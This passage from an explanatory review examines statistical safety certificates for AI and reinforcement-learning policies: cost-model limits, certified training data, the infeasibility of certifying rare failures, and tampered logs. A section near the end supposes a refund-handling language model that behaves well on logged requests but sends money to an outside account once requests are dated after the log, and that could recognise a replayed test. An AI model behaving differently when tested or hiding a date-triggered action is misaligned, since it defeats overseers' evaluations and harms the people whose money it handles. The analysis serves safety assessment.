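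The score also has no natural zero. Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the comparisons which score counts as harmless. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added training terms that pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave those terms out but still use zero as the limit in their main test of the guarantee.

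That test used the smallest of their three language models, with 1.5 billion parameters. In 30 trials with resampled training sets of 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model that was unsafe according to the cost model. This result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. All 30 candidates passed, so the trials don't show whether the safety test would catch an unsafe one.

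They also ran one trial at each of five limits from 0 to −12, holding back 4,000 examples for the safety test. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. As a check that doesn't depend on the cost model, they had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's answer less harmful for 46 prompts and more harmful for 29, with 25 ties.

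The guarantee assumes that the average score is normally distributed, though Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the scores are bounded. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts stay the same after deployment, but Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

Having people rate a random sample of the finished model's answers would give a more direct certificate. If they found no harmful answer among 300, the 95% upper bound on the share of the model's answers they would call harmful would be about 1%. Each new candidate model would need its own ratings.

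### A certificate on the training data

Haroon and Fleming certify the episodes that a policy learns to imitate. A labeler first picks the safer clip in each of 1,000 pairs of short clips. A network learns from these choices to score whole episodes. The labeler then marks 200 randomly drawn episodes as over or under the cost budget.

The procedure then uses fixed-order testing at δ = 0.1 to certify that at most a quarter of the selected episodes are over budget. It starts with the top-scoring 15% of episodes, then tries the top 20%, and so on.

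A clean training set doesn't guarantee a safe policy. When Haroon and Fleming trained policies only on episodes within budget, the policies still broke the budget on three of twenty tasks. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, well below the permitted quarter, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. (That selection had no certificate.)

They therefore also tested the policies directly in simulation. For each of fifteen tasks they trained five policies with different random seeds, ran each for 2,000 new episodes, and computed an empirical Bernstein bound on its average cost. On ten tasks, all five policies passed. With only 100 episodes, no policy could have passed, because the bound depends on the largest possible cost.

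On one of the failed tasks, which had a budget of 25, three policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had 27.6 and 59.1. Haroon and Fleming looked for warning signs visible before anyone ran the policies. Across all 75 training runs, they compared each policy's cost with the size of its training selection, the share of the data it kept and the share of its episodes that were over budget. After they removed differences between tasks, the rank correlations were 0.32, 0.36 and 0.30. Each measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation, which is too little to screen out a bad run.

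Haroon and Fleming conclude that only running a policy can reveal that it has misused its training data. Running an unsafe policy is harmless in a simulator, but in a clinic it would expose patients to that policy. An off-policy test of each trained policy might avoid this exposure, if the log contains enough of the actions the policy would take. In either case, a safety case needs evidence about the policy that people will use, because two runs of the same training method on the same task can produce policies that differ this much.

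### Unsafe policies among those that pass

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate policies, of which 900 are unsafe and 100 are safe. An unsafe policy passes with probability 5%, and a safe one passes with probability 60%. Then 45 unsafe and 60 safe policies pass, so 43% of the certified policies are unsafe, although every test met its guarantee at δ = 0.05.

The share of certified policies that are unsafe depends on how many candidates were safe. If half were safe, 25 of the 325 certified policies would be unsafe, or 8%. Unsafe policies pass at most 5% of the time, and those far above the limit pass much less often, especially with an exact bound. Lowering δ reduces the share, but it then takes more data to pass safe policies at the same rate. With δ = 0.005 and safe policies still passing 60% of the time, about 7% of the certified policies in the original example would be unsafe.

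Haroon and Fleming measured this effect by drawing new sets of 200 labels thousands of times for each task. The overall probability of issuing a wrong certificate never exceeded 7.8%, below the permitted 10%. Among the certificates issued, the share that were wrong varied enormously:

| Simulated task | Draws that gave a certificate | Wrong certificates among those issued |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
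| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% |

On the last two tasks even the best selection was over the limit, so a certificate could appear only by bad luck. Dividing δ by the probability of issuing a certificate at all gives a bound on the share that are wrong:

Pr(wrong | certified) ≤ δ / Pr(certified)

If the procedure issues a certificate 65% of the time and δ is 0.1, at most about 15% of its certificates are wrong. If it issues one only 5% of the time, the bound is 200%, which is uninformative.

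Haroon and Fleming propose reporting an estimate of Pr(certified) and the resulting bound alongside each certificate, both computed from the same 200 labels. Across 40 combinations of task and scoring network, the bound held in all 24 where the procedure issued certificates at least a tenth of the time. It failed in 15 of the other 16 because the estimate of Pr(certified) was too high.

### How rare a failure can be certified

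If a system fails independently with probability p in each episode, the chance of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper bound on p of about 3/n. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about three million episodes without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

Reweighting makes this much harder. In the running example, harm might occur only in episodes where every action is A. The target policy produces such episodes b times as often as the behavior policy, where b is the largest importance weight. If the target policy's harm rate is p, the rate in the log is only p/b, so n logged episodes without harm give an upper bound on p of about 3b/n.

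| Data | Clean episodes needed for one in a million |
|---|---|
| Target policy itself | 3 million |
| Log, T = 5 | 57 million |
| Log, T = 10 | 1.1 billion |
| Log, T = 20 | 380 billion |

Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for software decades ago in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a flight system that may fail with probability at most 10^−9 on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10^10 hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

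They also consider whether fixing bugs and extrapolating the falling failure rate could replace some of this testing. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions as programmers removed bugs. By extrapolation, they calculate that the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The same objection applies to an AI developer who finds failures, trains them away and extrapolates from the falling rate.

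Systems that rarely make decisions are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take an expected 1.14 million years for a program that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that handles one input a day. Many AI systems are also easy to run in parallel, so a company could quickly produce three million test conversations. Someone would still have to judge whether each was harmful, and Butler and Finelli note that this step can take longer than running the program.

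*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that combining testing with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets people validate higher levels of reliability, but not high enough for the most demanding requirements. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

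A long clean record is also limited evidence that future episodes will be clean. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start, then after n clean episodes the chance that the next n are also clean is only about one half. An AI system with a certified failure rate of one in a million could still fail ten times a day if it handles ten million episodes a day.

### Missing and invented records

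The bounds assume that the log is complete and accurate. Because a few episodes can have very large weights, tampering with a small number of them can reverse the result. In the running example at T = 5, suppose the target policy's true cost is 0.06, above the limit of 0.05. With 10,000 episodes, the empirical Bernstein bound is typically 0.099, so the policy fails. About 19 of those episodes contain five As and end in harm. If someone deletes them, the estimate falls from 0.06 to 0.025 and the bound falls to 0.046, so the policy passes.

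Invented records can make a policy look safer under the repaired bound, which weights the unspent cost. Adding 21 harmless episodes of five As each would lower its cost estimate from 0.06 to 0.022.

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) studies attacks that corrupt logged data. It finds that some high-confidence off-policy evaluation methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted episodes, and it proposes a more robust method.

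Records can also go missing by accident, for example if a hospital moves the files of injured patients to its legal department. An analyst who thinks that up to k episodes are missing should raise the estimate by up to kb/n, since each might have had the largest possible weight and ended in harm. For k = 19 in the example, this adds 0.036. At T = 20, a single missing episode could add 12.7, so no certificate is possible. The best protection is to have someone with no stake in the result store the log and count the episodes independently.

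### Systems that behave differently when tested

An off-policy test computes the target policy's action probabilities only in logged states. Suppose a language model that handles refunds behaves properly on every logged request, but would send money to an outside account if a request were dated after the end of the log. Every estimator would assign it a low cost, and more episodes from the same period would only tighten the bound around that low estimate. A software bug that depends on the date would have the same effect without any intent to deceive.

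Logs have an advantage over tests that people invent, since the recorded inputs come from real use and contain fewer signs of a test. This advantage weakens after the first decision, because each later state includes the old policy's past actions. A system that recognizes it would not have taken those actions could tell that it is looking at a replay.

Suppose a share s of episodes after deployment will contain situations that the log lacks. In the worst case, all of them end in harm. If the bound on the harm rate in the other episodes is 0.03 and the limit is 0.05, s can then be at most about 2%. Evidence about s has to come from comparing live inputs with the log after release, and this comparison can miss a feature that changes the system's behavior.

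### Arguments for and against relying on certificates

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He finds that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards therefore probably won't require it, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Certificates from logged data are also practical in some cases but not all. They can work when the harm occurs in one episode in fifty, episodes are short, and the new policy is close to the one that generated the log.

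Writing the argument out formally is useful even when the argument fails. Strigini says that doing so can show that a claim is outlandish, but that a similar, usually more modest claim might be provable with further evidence. For the insulin calculator, "this is safe" might become "under last year's conditions, low blood sugar occurs on at most one day in twenty". Certificates can also guide how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one, as in Conformal Policy Control.

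Haroon and Fleming's results suggest that refusing to certify also has practical value. On two navigation tasks, an established learning method exceeded the cost budget by nearly half when trained on all the data. When they retrained it on certified selections from four tasks, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. With a looser certificate that allowed 40% of the selected episodes to be over budget, the method exceeded the budget on at least one selection in every navigation task.

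The arguments against relying on certificates are strongest when the harm is rare and severe. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but in practice the bound is too loose for systems like avionics. Air travel is remarkably safe, as Strigini points out, but nobody could have established this from logged data before the first flight.

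A certificate may also make a safety case look stronger than it is. It quantifies sampling error, which may be the smallest source of doubt, while the safety case addresses hidden confounders and changes after deployment in only one sentence. A developer who chooses the cost measure, the limit and δ after seeing which combination passes can get a certificate for almost any policy, so a regulator should require developers to fix all three in advance. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee covers only the harms the user specified. This matters most for a general-purpose AI system, where the unspecified harms could include the most serious ones.
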